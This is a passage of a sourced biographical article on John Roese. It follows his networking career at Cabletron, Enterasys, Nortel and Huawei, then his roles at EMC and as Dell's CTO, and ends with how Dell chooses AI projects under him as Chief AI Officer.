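# John Roese: A Career from Networking Companies to Chief AI Officer of Dell Technologies

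## Networking, chips and telecommunications: Roese's posts before 2012

John Roese is an engineer and executive who serves as Global Chief Technology Officer and Chief AI Officer of Dell Technologies, the American maker of personal computers, servers and data storage. A chief technology officer, or CTO, decides which technologies a company develops or adopts, and often runs its research. A Chief AI Officer has authority over which AI projects a company pursues and how its staff build them. Roese took on the AI title in 2024. According to Dell's current biography of him, *John Roese*, his duties are to set long-range technology strategy and to speed up the use of AI at Dell and among its customers. ITPro's *Who is John Roese?* reports his warning that a person doing a Chief AI Officer's work without the title and the board's support may get neither a budget nor control.

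Roese came to Dell through EMC, a data storage company that he joined in October 2012 and that Dell later bought. For about two decades before that, he worked for makers of network equipment, chips and telephone systems. In his first blog post for EMC, he called himself a "serial CTO". Much of the published information about his career before EMC comes from later company biographies, which are in several places vaguer or more favorable to him than the press reports and technical documents of the time.

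Research Money's *John Roese*, a notice of his appointment at Nortel in 2006, lists his degree as a bachelor's in electrical engineering from the University of New Hampshire. ITPro gives the subject as electrical and computing engineering, and his birthplace as Boston.

### Cabletron

Cabletron Systems made the equipment that carries data around office networks, and its revenues once passed $1 billion a year, according to IT World Canada's *In conversation with Enterasys CEO Chris Crowell*. Roese started his career there and rose to be its global CTO, as EMC (2012) told the press when it hired him. The year he started is uncertain, but he became CTO shortly before a Cabletron announcement that calls him "recently-appointed", later preserved on a blog as *Cabletron Drives Network Security and Authentication Standards for Wired and Wireless Networking* (2006). Cabletron was then promising products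 for the first half of 2000, so the announcement must date from about 1999.

Later reports link Roese's time at Cabletron to SecureFast, a way of moving data quickly between groups of machines. A network splits data into packets, each with a source address and a destination address. A switch forwards packets by a simple lookup in hardware, while a router does the slower work of finding a path from one part of the network to another. Tech Monitor reported that Cabletron's switches routed only the first packet of a conversation and switched the rest. According to Cabletron, rival products had to route every packet that crossed between two groups.

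Ruffen, Len and Yanacek (1999) describe how this worked in *Cabletron's SecureFast VLAN Operational Model*. An administrator sorts machines into virtual local area networks (VLANs), whose members behave as if they shared one cable even when they are in different buildings. When a machine sends its first packet to a new destination, its switch reads the source and destination addresses and checks whether the policy of the VLANs concerned is "open" or "secure". If the policy allows the connection, the switches along the path program it into their hardware. They can then forward later packets immediately if they have the same two addresses and arrive at the same port. The VLANs also limit how far broadcast messages spread.

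Computerwoche, in a 2006 report of his move to Nortel, called Roese "a key architect" of SecureFast. Three Cabletron employees wrote the operational model, and Roese was not one of them. This is weak evidence against the credit, since the people who write up a product are often not the ones who designed it. But the claim then rests on a news report published about ten years after the work.

A library's catalogue lists Roese's *Switched LAN's* (1998) as a 402-page McGraw-Hill book on implementing, operating and maintaining switched local area networks (LANs). It names the author as John J. Roese, and Converge Digest's *Nortel Appoints Ex-Broadcom Exec as CTO* (2006) gives the same middle initial. A bookseller's entry for *Switched LANs* has the same ISBN but lists 352 pages. It dates publication to 1 June 1998 and mentions coverage of DHCP, the protocol that automatically gives a machine its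 network address when it joins a network.

### Enterasys and the network login

Cabletron split into four companies in 2000, and Roese went with Enterasys Networks, which sold network infrastructure and security. According to Computerwoche, he was deputy CTO there and then CTO. His best documented technical work spans the two companies and concerns a gap in the office networks of the 1990s. People dialling in from home had to prove who they were, but anyone in the building could get on the network just by plugging a computer into a socket.

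The remedy became IEEE 802.1X, a standard from the engineering body that also sets the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Congdon (1999), an engineer at Hewlett Packard, outlined the proposal at an IEEE meeting in Montreal that July. The switch at the edge of the network would relay a login exchange between the newly connected machine and a central server, then open or close the port depending on the result. Jain, Congdon and colleagues' *Port Based Network Access Control*, a submission to the IEEE on the subject, lists seven engineers from seven organisations, the last of them John Roese of Cabletron.

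Later descriptions slightly overstate Roese's role. Hargis (2002) told customers in *User Authentication in the Enterprise Network*, a set of Enterasys slides, that Roese "co-authored the standard". The submission supports only the narrower claim that he co-wrote an early proposal, which an IEEE working group then turned into a standard. Cabletron's announcement also calls him a co-author of the standard, but adds that the IEEE work had "just begun".

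He is also an author of RFC 3580, *IEEE 802.1X Remote Authentication Dial In User Service (RADIUS) Usage Guidelines* (Congdon, Aboba and colleagues, 2003). RFCs, or "Requests for Comments", are numbered documents in which engineers publish the internet's technical specifications. The title page names five authors, from Hewlett Packard, Microsoft, Trapeze Networks, Cisco and Enterasys, and lists Roese of Enterasys last. There is no way to tell how much of the text he wrote.

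Its subject is the use of 802.1X together with RADIUS, an older protocol that companies already ran to check the passwords of dial-in users. The exchange has three parties: the machine that wants access (the "supplicant"), the switch or wireless access point it connects to (the "authenticator"), and the server that holds the accounts. With the order of messages from Hargis's slides and the contents from the RFC, a login runs like this:

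1. The machine connects. The switch sends it a request for an identity, and the machine returns one, typically a user name.
2. The switch copies the name into a RADIUS message called an Access-Request and sends it to the server. It can add its own network address, the number of the port, and the hardware addresses of both the switch and the machine, so that the server has a record of where the person is connecting as well as who they claim to be.
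3. The server replies with a challenge, which the switch passes on. The machine answers with its credentials, and the switch forwards those in turn. The method of proof can vary: a password, a digital certificate, a smart card.
4. The server sends either an Access-Accept or an Access-Reject. The switch must act on that verdict alone. A faulty server could wrap a "success" message inside a rejection, and the RFC tells implementers to ignore the inner message when the two conflict.
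5. An acceptance can carry conditions. The server can assign the machine to a VLAN, by a number from 1 to 4094, name a list of filters for its traffic, or set the number of seconds before the user must log in again.
6. When the session ends, the switch can report the reason to the accounting server, for example a logout, a lost connection, a failed second login or a reset by an administrator.

The fifth step matters most for the rest of Roese's work at Enterasys because it lets a company decide, when a person logs in, what that person may access. A laptop can move around a campus and stay in the same VLAN.

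The RFC is "informational", which means that it sets no internet standard. Congdon and colleagues published it as an independent submission, without the endorsement of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets those standards. The same material forms a non-binding appendix to 802.1X itself. Congdon and colleagues also acknowledged weaknesses. The IEEE had developed 802.1X for wired networks, and on some wireless equipment of the time all machines shared one encryption key, so any of them could read the others' traffic or impersonate them. The RFC refers implementers to the separate wireless security specifications.

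Enterasys based its sales pitch on this kind of login. As Hargis described it in 2002, the company's User Personalized Network checked a user's name and credentials, assigned the person a role such as sales, executive or research, and switched on the services for that role, from email to voice calls. An Enterasys manager told IT World Canada that once the network has identified you, "the switch goes out and finds your policy." Administrators, who at the time wrote rules for addresses and ports, would instead write them for job roles, and the rules would apply wherever the person logged in. In 2006, Converge Digest credited Roese as the principal architect of both the User Personalized Network and the later "Secure Networking" line.

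Secure Networking applied the same idea to everything that happened after login. Roese told IT World Canada that a network should examine "the context of the packet" as well as its content, meaning who sent it, from where, and as part of which conversation. The company's new product, Dynamic Intrusion Response, connected an intrusion detector to the network's management software so that the network could isolate a source of trouble automatically. Dan McLean, an analyst at the research firm IDC Canada, thought security suited a company with Enterasys's technical reputation, but he expected every rival to make the same promise. Buyers had little evidence beyond the vendors' own claims, and Enterasys was asking analysts to devise a way of measuring competing products.

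Roese's patents are in the same areas of policy-based networking, location-based services and security. Converge Digest reported 16 "granted and pending" in 2006, EMC reported 20 granted and pending in 2012, and Dell now gives a figure of more than 20, also including pending applications. ITPro wrote that he "holds 20 patents" without mentioning pending applications.

Sources differ on his other titles at Enterasys. EMC's announcement lists him as Chief Marketing Officer and Chief Information Security Officer as well as CTO. MIT Technology Review's *John Roese*, a speaker's biography from his Dell years, lists Chief Information Officer instead of the security post, and Dell's page also lists "CIO". A Chief Information Officer runs a company's information systems, while the security officer is responsible for protecting them. The 2006 reports of his career don't mention either job or the marketing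 post.

### Broadcom and Nortel

Broadcom designed communications chips and had other firms manufacture them. Roese worked there for sixteen months at most. He was still CTO of Enterasys on 21 February 2005, when *Enterasys CTO John Roese to Present* (Torres, 2005) announced his conference talk on internet telephony, and by June 2006 he was leaving Broadcom for Nortel. Reports from 2006 give his title as vice president and CTO for networking technologies, with a focus on unified communications (voice, messaging and similar services over one network). He was therefore the technology chief of one area of Broadcom's business, which is consistent with EMC's description of him as "a CTO at Broadcom". His own blog post has just "CTO at Broadcom", in a list of companies where he had "mostly" been global CTO.

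Roese then took a far bigger job at Nortel Networks, a Canadian company that made equipment for telephone carriers and businesses and had 32,550 employees at the end of 2007. He started as CTO on 28 June 2006, according to CRN's *Nortel Names New CTO*, replacing an interim CTO. He worked from the research headquarters in Ottawa, reported to the chief executive, Mike Zafirovski, and was in charge of research strategy and its execution. Zafirovski wanted him to be the "spiritual leader" of more than 12,000 engineers and developers.

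The staff figure thus dates from his appointment. The budget of $1.7 billion a year comes from EMC's announcement six years later, but it is consistent with Nortel's accounts. Research Money's *Nortel decentralizes R&D, cuts CTO position* (2008) put the company's research spending at $417 million in the third quarter of 2007 and $441 million in the second quarter of 2008, which are annual rates of $1.67 billion and $1.76 billion. The $1.7 billion is therefore roughly what all of Nortel spent on research, and EMC described his authority over it as "functional responsibility".

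How he spent the money is less clear. In his last Nortel blog post, he wrote that the company had brought him in to "help correct many years of neglect on R&D" and that his staff had developed technology "core to the new strategy". In 2008 Nortel brought out new products in unified communications, his field at Broadcom, and in virtualization, the running of several software machines on one physical computer. In his EMC post, he also listed "innovating in the world of mobile broadband (LTE)", but the list covered his whole career and he did not say which company he meant. LTE is the standard behind fourth-generation mobile networks. None of the 2006 and 2008 reports of his Nortel position mentions it, so it remains unproven that he had a leading part in Nortel's LTE work.

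Roese's job at Nortel ended with the slump of 2008. *Nortel cuts jobs, shakes up management* (Moritz, 2008) reported that on 10 November Nortel announced a quarterly loss of $3.4 billion, mostly from write-downs, and 1,300 job cuts on top of an earlier 1,200. Several executives, including Roese, would leave at the end of the year. Nortel abolished his post and the central research organisation, and moved each research group into the business unit it served. Roese defended the decision in a blog post quoted in InternetNews' *Nortel Sheds Billions and its CTO* (2008). He conceded that Nortel would lose some "leverage and efficiency", but judged that faster decisions were worth the loss.

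Roese, who had led research at Nortel, left on 1 January 2009. The company filed for bankruptcy protection later that month, according to InternetNews' *Nortel CEO Departs as Losses Continue* (2009). His organisation had already been broken up by then, and the bankruptcy scattered its people. Roese later described how some of Nortel's best engineers in Ottawa "walked across the street" to a new Huawei laboratory.

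### Huawei

Roese did not follow them immediately. In an on-stage interview in October 2011, published by AllThingsD as *John Roese on Redefining Huawei and the Democratization of Smartphones* (2011), he said that after "four Fortune 500 CTO roles" he had more or less left the industry and considered a doctorate in cultural anthropology. (The Fortune 500 ranks American companies, and Nortel was Canadian. The interviewer also mistakenly introduced him as Nortel's former CEO.) EMC says he was also a founding partner of ICT Advisory Group LLC but gives no date for the firm. His former staff, by then at Huawei, later recommended him.

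By 2010, China-based Huawei was the world's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, with revenues of $29 billion that year. RCR Wireless' *John Roese to head up Huawei's R&D efforts in North America* (2010) reported his hiring on 30 November 2010 as senior vice president and general manager of North American research and development in Santa Clara, California. The hire followed "a run of recent setbacks" for the company in the United States. One dispute at the time concerned 3Leaf, an insolvent Santa Clara start-up. According to Huawei's own account, published by RCR Wireless as *Building a better future based on mutual trust and understanding*, its American subsidiary Futurewei bought some of 3Leaf's assets in May and July 2010, and Huawei later withdrew from the deal.

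Dell's biography also uses the name Futurewei for this stage of his career, and its list of employers does not mention Huawei. Roese did name Huawei when he wrote at EMC that he had led Futurewei, "the advanced technology development organization of the giant Chinese company Huawei". The press at the time, and EMC in 2012, called him head of North American research, a broader title that also covered Canada.

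His task was to expand the organisation. He told Lev-Ram (2012), in *Huawei is here to stay*, that it had grown from roughly 300 people when he arrived to about 1,000, all senior technical staff, and that Huawei had spent between $200 million and $300 million on research in the United States the year before. He opened or enlarged laboratories where the specialists already lived, in San Diego for handsets, in Chicago, Ottawa and Bridgewater, New Jersey, for cellular networks, and in Santa Clara for nearly everything else. Oracle's purchase of the computer maker Sun helped recruitment because it unsettled Sun's engineers.

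The work he described in 2011 ranged from solar cells to optical networks. He was most enthusiastic about cloud computing and hoped a stripped-down design could cut the cost of storage to a tenth. He also discussed mobile broadband in more detail than in any surviving material from his Nortel years. He said LTE networks then gave a user 20 to 30 megabits per second, and his engineers were aiming for hundreds of megabits or more. Because faster radios alone would not be enough, he wanted carriers to add many small transmitters on lamp posts and walls, beneath the big masts. Each phone would keep a long-range connection for control signals and add a faster one whenever it came near a small transmitter. If his LTE claim refers mainly to his work at one employer, that employer is more likely to be Huawei.

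In a second post, Roese headed Huawei's Enterprise Global Competency Center. Huawei had just begun selling to ordinary businesses as well as to telephone carriers. In 2012, EMC described the centre as developing products for the new market and supporting Huawei's sales and marketing teams worldwide. ITPro reports that Roese set up the centre.

Both interviewers asked Roese about American distrust of his employer, Huawei. When Ina Fried of AllThingsD asked whether any of the concerns were legitimate, he replied that "none of the concerns are legitimate in the reality", but that perception mattered. Lev-Ram raised lawsuits and sales to Iran and the Taliban. Roese called the prevailing view of the company historical and perhaps "biased and uninformed", and conceded that some of it "might have been true in 1999 or 2004". His main argument was that carriers depended on foreign suppliers. He said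 that no North American supplier was left after Nortel, so a carrier building a wireless network could choose only among a Swedish, a Finnish, a French and two Chinese companies, and that a country that shut out the best technology would put itself at a disadvantage.

This was a fair economic point, and he was well placed to make it. It did not answer the security objection that a government might misuse even good equipment, and he offered buyers no way to rule that out. He was also speaking as a Huawei executive, and he told Lev-Ram that his job was to "teach who we are and what we do". The distrust continued after he left. In September 2025, thirteen years after his departure, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional panel on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Futurewei alleging that it served Beijing's aims in the bodies that set internet standards, and asked for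 information about its American operations and its ties to Huawei.

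## EMC, the Dell merger and outside board roles

EMC announced on 2 October 2012 that Roese had joined as CTO. He reported to Jeremy Burton, executive vice president for product operations and marketing, and would help shape the company's strategy in cloud computing, "big data" (the analysis of very large data sets) and "trusted IT" (roughly, security and data protection).

He replaced Jeff Nick, who had been CTO for eight years. Nick stayed at EMC in a new CTO post under its chief strategist, Paul Maritz, responsible for big data and emerging applications. Roese therefore had the main title but shared one of his three subjects with Nick. SiliconANGLE's *EMC CTO Lineup Change a Big Data Strategy* (2012) connected Nick's move with rumours of a spin-off of Cloud Foundry, a software platform from VMware, which EMC controlled. EMC's side had denied the rumours. Roese later chaired the foundation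 that took charge of Cloud Foundry.

In his first EMC blog post, Roese wrote that he had not been looking for a new job when the company called him, but he accepted because he thought computing was entering a new era. He predicted that over the next decade businesses would move from closed private systems to "complex hybrid environments", in which a company runs some of its work on its own machines and some in a public cloud. He also expected that mobile devices would become the main way to reach the network, that people would create and use far more data, and that the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with a network connection, would reach "trillions of nodes on the internet, not billions".

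Roese's hybrid forecast has held up best. Darrow (2017) pointed out in *A Longtime Hardware Exec Steps Down at Dell Technologies* that by 2017 Dell was selling equipment for customers' own data centers while also working with Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds were taking much of that business. The forecast also suited a storage company, since a hybrid system still needs storage on the customer's premises. Roese was right about mobile access for consumers, but most office work still happens on PCs. Industry estimates of connected devices in the mid-2020s were in the tens of billions, not the trillions he forecast. He gave no date for that number, but the decade he was writing about ended in 2022.

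By 2016, his job at EMC included engineering as well as strategy. According to the Cloud Foundry Foundation's *Cloud Foundry Announces 2016 Board of Directors* (2016), he led hardware and platform engineering, research and development for telecommunications and service providers, and "advanced innovation". He had also brought EMC "fully into" OpenStack, free software that lets a company run a cloud on its own machines. EMC worked on three parts: Cinder, which gives a virtual machine the equivalent of a disk; Swift, which stores each item as a separate object with its own identifier; and Manila, which provides shared files. EMC did this presumably because customers who built clouds with OpenStack would still need storage equipment, and it wanted them to be able to use its own.

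### The merger with Dell

Dell and EMC announced on 12 October 2015 that Dell would buy EMC for about $67 billion. Fortune (2015) reported that EMC's shareholders would receive about $33.15 a share, with $24.05 in cash and the rest in tracking stock, which is stock in the buyer meant to follow the value of one part of its business, in this case VMware. Silver Lake (2015), the investment firm that led the purchase with Michael Dell and his investment company, said that VMware would remain an independent, publicly traded company.

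The deal took eleven months. EMC's shareholders approved it on 19 July 2016, and China's Ministry of Commerce gave the last approval. Fortune (2016) valued it at roughly $63 billion by then and called it the largest technology merger on record. The cash part had not changed, so the fall in value presumably came from the VMware part. The merger closed on 7 September 2016. Dell Technologies' *Historic Dell and EMC Merger Complete; Forms World’s Largest Privately-Controlled Tech Company* (2016) calls the merged business a "$74 billion" company, a figure from combined accounts for the year to January 2016. Its largest parts were Dell's PC business and Dell EMC, which sold servers, storage and networking.

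Roese publicly defended the merger while it was pending, and Burt (2016), in *EMC CTO*, reported his argument and those of two critics. Vinod Khosla, an investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called the purchase a good financial move for Michael Dell that would "set back innovation". Meg Whitman, chief executive of the rival Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had told her staff that Dell would take on almost $50 billion of debt and pay about $2.5 billion a year in interest, leaving less money for research and other important work.

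Roese replied that EMC was good at innovating on a large scale because it developed technology internally while also funding and buying start-ups. Private control would also free the company from the stock market's quarterly expectations. It could redirect the average of $3.5 billion a year that went to share buybacks and dividends.

If both sides' figures are right, Dell had about $1 billion a year left after interest, before repaying any principal. Nothing obliged Dell to spend that on research, and it was already looking for buyers for several of its businesses to reduce the debt. The argument about quarterly expectations applied only until December 2018, when Dell returned to the stock market. Roese had a good case that the merger need not leave research short of money, but he did not show that it would lead to more research.

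Roese remained a CTO throughout, though his title changed. The Cloud Foundry Foundation listed him as senior vice president and CTO of EMC in March 2016, while a speaker's biography from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, listed him as an executive vice president as the merger approached. After the merger, Cloud Communications' *Cloud Foundry Names Abby Kearns Executive Director, Chip Childers CTO* gave his title as CTO and executive vice president of "Cross Product Operation" at Dell EMC. He therefore began in the merged group as technology chief of only its infrastructure business.

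Clay's *Who is the CTO of Dell?*, a profile from a business-data company, says Roese next became Global CTO for Products and Operations in September 2019. Jeff Clarke, the vice chairman who had taken charge of both PCs and data center equipment in 2017, ran that area. MIT Technology Review also gives Roese the title of president. The 2019 date is uncertain because a Cloud Foundry press release still called him "Dell EMC global CTO" in April 2020. By September 2022, a membership list from the FCC (2022), the US communications regulator, gave his title as Global CTO of Dell Technologies. Dell's biography describes him as "joining Dell in 2012", which is true only if you include his four years at EMC before the merger.

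### Work as Dell's CTO

Roese has described the job mainly as making sure Dell does not miss major changes in technology. He told Kell (2025), in *Dell’s employees had 800 different gen AI ideas*, that Dell had to stay competitive in technologies such as AI, quantum computing and blockchain without investing in ones that would be a bad fit. If such a change caught the company "flat footed," he said, "I should be fired."

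The largest project Roese has claimed as CTO was expanding Dell's total addressable market. By his account, it grew from $600 billion to $2 trillion over five years as Dell sought business in telecommunications, data management, cloud services and AI.

A total addressable market is an estimate of what all customers spend, usually in a year, on the kinds of product a company sells or could sell, including what they buy from competitors. Dell's revenue at the time was nearly $90 billion a year, which is about 4.5 percent of $2 trillion or 15 percent of $600 billion. A company that decides to compete in a new field can add that whole field to its addressable market before selling anything there, so the estimate can more than triple while revenue stays the same.

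The $2 trillion is therefore a measure of ambition, and Kell does not report how it was calculated. Dell had already used the same number in its 2016 merger announcement, for the whole information technology market. It is unclear how far the two estimates overlap, but part of the increase may come from counting more of an existing market. Dell's sales in each of the new fields would be a better test. Kell reports that Dell shipped $2.9 billion of AI servers in a single quarter and had unfilled orders for another $4.5 billion. His article gives no comparable figures for telecommunications, the field in which Roese has argued his case most publicly.

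### 5G and American wireless equipment

In *5G*, a 2020 Dell Technologies blog post, Roese wrote that the United States had no large-scale makers of equipment for fifth-generation mobile networks. The networks American carriers then sold as 5G were mostly 4G networks with new equipment added. He thought dependence on foreign suppliers created security, economic and political risks, and he asked the government to share the cost of bringing American companies into the market.

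Roese preferred Open RAN. The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the rest of it, and carriers have traditionally bought it as a package from one supplier. Open RAN sets common interfaces so that carriers can combine radios, software and servers from different companies. A newcomer can then sell one component without building a whole network. Roese acknowledged the main technical weakness, that parts from different makers may not work well together, and proposed that a coalition of companies integrate them, as companies do in cloud computing. He named Dell as one company that could help, so his employer stood to gain from the policy he was asking for.

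In an interview with MeriTalk (2022), a news outlet for government technology, he said the recent infrastructure law had put money into broadband, which increased demand without creating American suppliers. He gave the example of wireless service on tribal lands. If the government required equipment for every generation from 2G to 5G, new American companies could not bid, because they would not build the older generations. They could bid if it asked for modern data services over Open RAN. Roese, who had been Nortel's last head of central research, also warned that the country had perhaps a decade before its experienced wireless engineers were gone, since Lucent, Motorola and Nortel had left the business.

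On 21 July 2022, Roese told a conference in Washington that "the U.S. won't lead in 5G". MeriTalk reported that he wanted a "national effort" to compete in 6G, which engineers expected around 2030. The effort would include tax incentives, much more research, support for Open RAN and investment by large companies. He said the country had eight years to do it.

At Huawei in 2012, Roese had made the same observation about suppliers but used it to defend carriers' access to Chinese equipment. At Dell, he argued that America should have its own suppliers again. Each conclusion suited his employer, but the two do not strictly contradict each other, because a country can buy abroad while it tries to build an industry at home.

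The observation is mostly correct. Fierce Network (2024) reported that no American vendor had a significant share of the 5G infrastructure market, and quoted a National Science Foundation program director, speaking for himself, as saying "we fell asleep at the wheel". A former FCC chair gave a similar warning in RCR Wireless News' *Former FCC Chair Ajit Pai warning America has lost 5G lead to China* (2025). But Roese overstated it when he told MeriTalk that there were "zero U.S.-based wireless technology companies". Qualcomm, a leading designer of phone chips, is American. The claim is true only of companies that supply complete mobile networks.

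People also disagree about what it means to lead in 5G. *The Strategic Imperative of U.S. Leadership in Next-Generation Networks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the United States the world's "5G-powered innovation hub", with much more coverage than Europe, and presents China as trying to catch up. This is compatible with most of what Roese said, since a country can build good networks with foreign equipment. How much reliance on foreign equipment matters depends mainly on the security risk of the suppliers, and two of the largest, Ericsson and Nokia, come from countries allied with the United States.

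### Directorships

Dell's biography of Roese lists nearly all his outside posts as board roles, but they differ in power. Directors vote on an organisation's decisions and share legal responsibility for them, while advisory board members give opinions that management can ignore.

His most important directorship is at Xerox, a printer and copier maker that is trying to earn more from software and services. Shareholders first elected him on 22 May 2024, as one of six new members of a nine-person board, according to Xerox (2024). They re-elected him on 20 May 2026 by 61.1 million votes to 1.9 million, according to Xerox's *Form 8-K* (2026), and his one-year term runs until the 2027 annual meeting. He sits on the audit and finance committees, and the board classes him as independent, according to Xerox's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). He had held no other public company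 directorship in the previous five years. The notice's account of his career follows Dell's biography almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence for his earlier titles.

Roese had a longer role at the Cloud Foundry Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after the Cloud Foundry platform. Developers use the platform to run applications on a choice of clouds without setting up the servers themselves. EMC was a founding member, and Roese spoke for it in the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Foundry Foundation Established to Advance Platform-as-a-Service*. He was chairman by March 2016 and held the post until April 2020, when he was replaced by Paul Fazzone of VMware, which Dell then controlled. The Cloud Foundry Foundation (2020) said he would then stay on the board as Dell EMC's representative, but Dell's current biography lists the seat among his past ones. The board managed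 the foundation's business affairs, while separate project committees made the technical decisions, so his chairmanship doesn't show that he directed the software's design.

He also sits on the governing board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works to make freely shared software safer. OpenSSF lists Roese as a board member for Dell. An older Dell biography mistakenly calls the foundation the "Open Source Software Foundation", but Dell now uses the correct name. According to OpenSSF, the governing board is responsible for the overall management of the foundation. Software companies have a direct interest in the foundation's work because their products contain a great deal of open-source code that they did not write.

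Roese's role at the Purdue Research Foundation is harder to classify. The foundation is a non-profit corporation that supports Purdue University in Indiana, partly by helping to bring its technology into use. Sixteen directors govern it and meet quarterly, according to the Purdue Research Foundation's *Governance*. Dell and Xerox both list Roese as a current director, but Xerox's text largely repeats Dell's, so the two count as little more than one source. An earlier MeriTalk biography instead listed him on an advisory board of technology leaders for "Lab to Life", a joint program of the foundation and the university. He may have moved from the advisory board to the board of directors, or the later biographies may have shortened his title.

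Most of Roese's past directorships are undated. He sat on the boards of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), which develops technical standards for North American telephone and data networks, and One Laptop Per Child, which set out to supply cheap computers to schoolchildren in poor countries. He had left the One Laptop Per Child board by March 2016. He was also a director of four smaller companies. Blade Networks, which began as part of Nortel, made switches for servers. Pingtel made internet telephone systems, and Roese helped it release its sipX software as open source. Bering Media was a Canadian online advertising company, and Nexoya is a Swiss maker of marketing software. His MIT Technology Review biography, from about 2020, already listed all of these except Nexoya.

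### Advisory seats

Dell also lists "Federal Communications Commission CSRIC 8" among the boards Roese has served on. The Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC) advises the FCC but cannot make rules. For its eighth term, FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel added members from federal agencies and public interest groups. She said critics had objected to private companies' "outsized voice" on the council, Radio World reported.

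Roese represented Dell on the FCC's Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council. According to the FCC, he and Micaela Giuhat of Microsoft led one of the council's working groups, which studied how virtualization could make 5G networks secure and reliable. In a virtualized network, software on ordinary servers does work that once needed specialised equipment. Dell sells such servers, but the group also had members from Nokia, Verizon, Qualcomm and the National Security Agency, so Dell's was one interest among several. The council scheduled its last meeting of the term for 26 June 2023, according to the FCC's *Federal Advisory Committee Act; Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council* (2023). Roese has also been on the industry advisory board of NYU Wireless, a research center at New York University.

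Profiles differ on Roese's roles at Telstra, the Australian telephone company, and Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment. ITPro writes that he sat on the "boards" of both. Clay, an automated business profile, lists him on Ericsson's industry advisory board from 2013 to 2015 and on Telstra's from 2015 to 2017. Clay is not a strong source by itself, but Dell's own list of his board seats includes several small start-ups but not Telstra or Ericsson. Dell would be unlikely to leave out two directorships at companies that large, so both seats were almost certainly advisory.

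## Chief AI Officer at Dell since 2024

Dell created the post of Chief AI Officer in September 2023, about a year before Roese took it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had let people without technical training try generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Dell's employees soon had about 800 ideas for using it at work, and the company's leaders wanted one senior person to sort through them.

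Dell chose Jeff Boudreau as chief AI officer. He had run its server and storage business for four years. Jeff Clarke, the vice chairman and chief operating officer, told staff in an email that Dell needed "dedicated leadership to drive our AI strategy across the company", according to CRN's *Dell names Jeff Boudreau chief AI officer, creates AI business unit*. Boudreau's job was to find uses for AI in each part of the business, set common technical designs, build AI into Dell's products and lead a center that made the company's AI policies. Michael Dell and Clarke created the role partly to "make a statement", Boudreau said in ITPro's *Dell Technologies doesn’t know where AI is headed* (2024).

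Roese later gave a blunter reason in The Stack's *Dell’s Chief AI Officer on “creating gods” and building an enterprise stack*. He said that a single generative AI project needs a great deal of computing power and data, and that Dell, like most of its customers, had far too many such projects. It wanted someone with "the authority to bring order to the chaos". Boudreau described the same disorder in CRN's *Dell Chief AI Officer Jeff Boudreau*, saying that few projects had a good business case. Several teams, each using a different database, were separately building retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up relevant company documents before it answers.

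The exact date of the handover to Roese is uncertain. CRN's *Dell chief AI officer* still called Boudreau the company's AI chief on 27 June 2024, and he kept the title into early July. By early October, Dell's website gave Roese both titles. ITPro's *Dell Technologies CTO*, an interview from a Dell conference in London that year, puts his appointment within the previous 12 weeks. Dell's web pages can't narrow the date further, because Dell's *Jeff Boudreau* still listed Boudreau as Chief AI Officer in late October.

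Roese reports to Clarke and Michael Dell, and The Stack says he has the authority to decide on AI investments and the order of projects. Kell calls him the "decider-in-chief". TechRepublic, reporting on a Dell briefing in late 2024, describes more limited authority, with every AI project needing approval from Roese, Clarke and the chief information officer, Doug Schmidt. If all three must agree, Roese can block a project but can't approve one alone.

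### How Dell chooses its projects

Before anyone proposes an AI project, Roese asks what the company does better than its rivals. His answer for Dell was services, supply chain, engineering and sales, and those four areas get most of the resources for AI. Kell reported that human resources and finance had no generative AI tools by January 2025 because Roese didn't expect a large enough return there. Dell might instead license AI features from the makers of its personnel software. But Boudreau had told CRN the previous spring that he had just added a use in "finance ops". Either Dell dropped it or the two men meant different kinds of tool.

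Anyone with an idea must then show its expected return on investment (ROI), the financial gain from a project compared with its cost. According to Kell, a project has to increase revenue, widen profit margins, cut costs or offset a serious risk to the business. Dell's staff wait until a project has met this requirement before they ask how mature the technology is, whether it is secure, whether to fund the project and whether the lawyers approve.

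This order spares the specialists from reviewing projects that would be worth little even if they worked. But it also means that the people who want the project estimate its financial value when they know least about whether the tool will work. Roese did not explain in these interviews how Dell checks these estimates.

Roese does not ask the heads of Dell's business units to agree on priorities. He told ITPro that Dell tried that first and it "went nowhere". If 15 leaders each bring a project and vote on which should go first, he said, each votes for their own, which is what Dell pays them to do.

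The business units also don't choose the technology. In SiliconANGLE's *From avatars to AI factories* (2025), Roese said everyone who brought him an idea also had an opinion about which software to use, and that Dell would have ended up with about 300 AI tools if it had accepted every suggestion. An internal review board checks whether a requested tool duplicates one Dell already has and whether it suits the need. According to The Stack, Dell found that four kinds of tool covered most of its needs: a coding assistant, a system for producing and organising content, a chatbot that uses RAG, and a framework for building agents.

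Dell used this method to choose a coding assistant. It considered GitHub Copilot, a popular cloud service, but disliked the pricing and thought the product fit poorly with Dell's values. Roese also warned that a company that sends its source code to an outside service can't be sure the code will stay confidential. Dell chose a product called Codeium and ran it on its own machines. Just before the installation began, Meta released a rival model, Code Llama, and some of Roese's staff wanted to switch. He and other executives refused because Dell would get no return from a tool until people used it. About 20,000 engineers got the assistant, and Roese told ITPro that it had increased their productivity. His warning about cloud services was reasonable, but Dell had a commercial interest in it, since it sells the kind of equipment companies need to run such tools themselves.

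Roese would start with projects that make or save enough money to pay for the next ones. He calls this a flywheel, and he said an HR project would slow it down. He thinks companies learn very little from the easy, uncontroversial first project that consultants often recommend. He does accept one shortcut, avoiding heavily regulated uses, where compliance costs are high.

Much of this was in place before Roese took over. Boudreau had already made top-down decisions to stop projects and narrow the work to four areas. He did not name the areas to CRN, and they may not have matched Roese's exactly. Boudreau said that Dell had added a supply chain project after its first four, while Roese was already listing supply chain among his four areas in May 2024. Their criteria differed more clearly. Boudreau judged ideas on business growth, productivity and customer experience, while Roese put a single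 financial test first, so a project that pleased customers would have to show how that made money.

### Next Best Action

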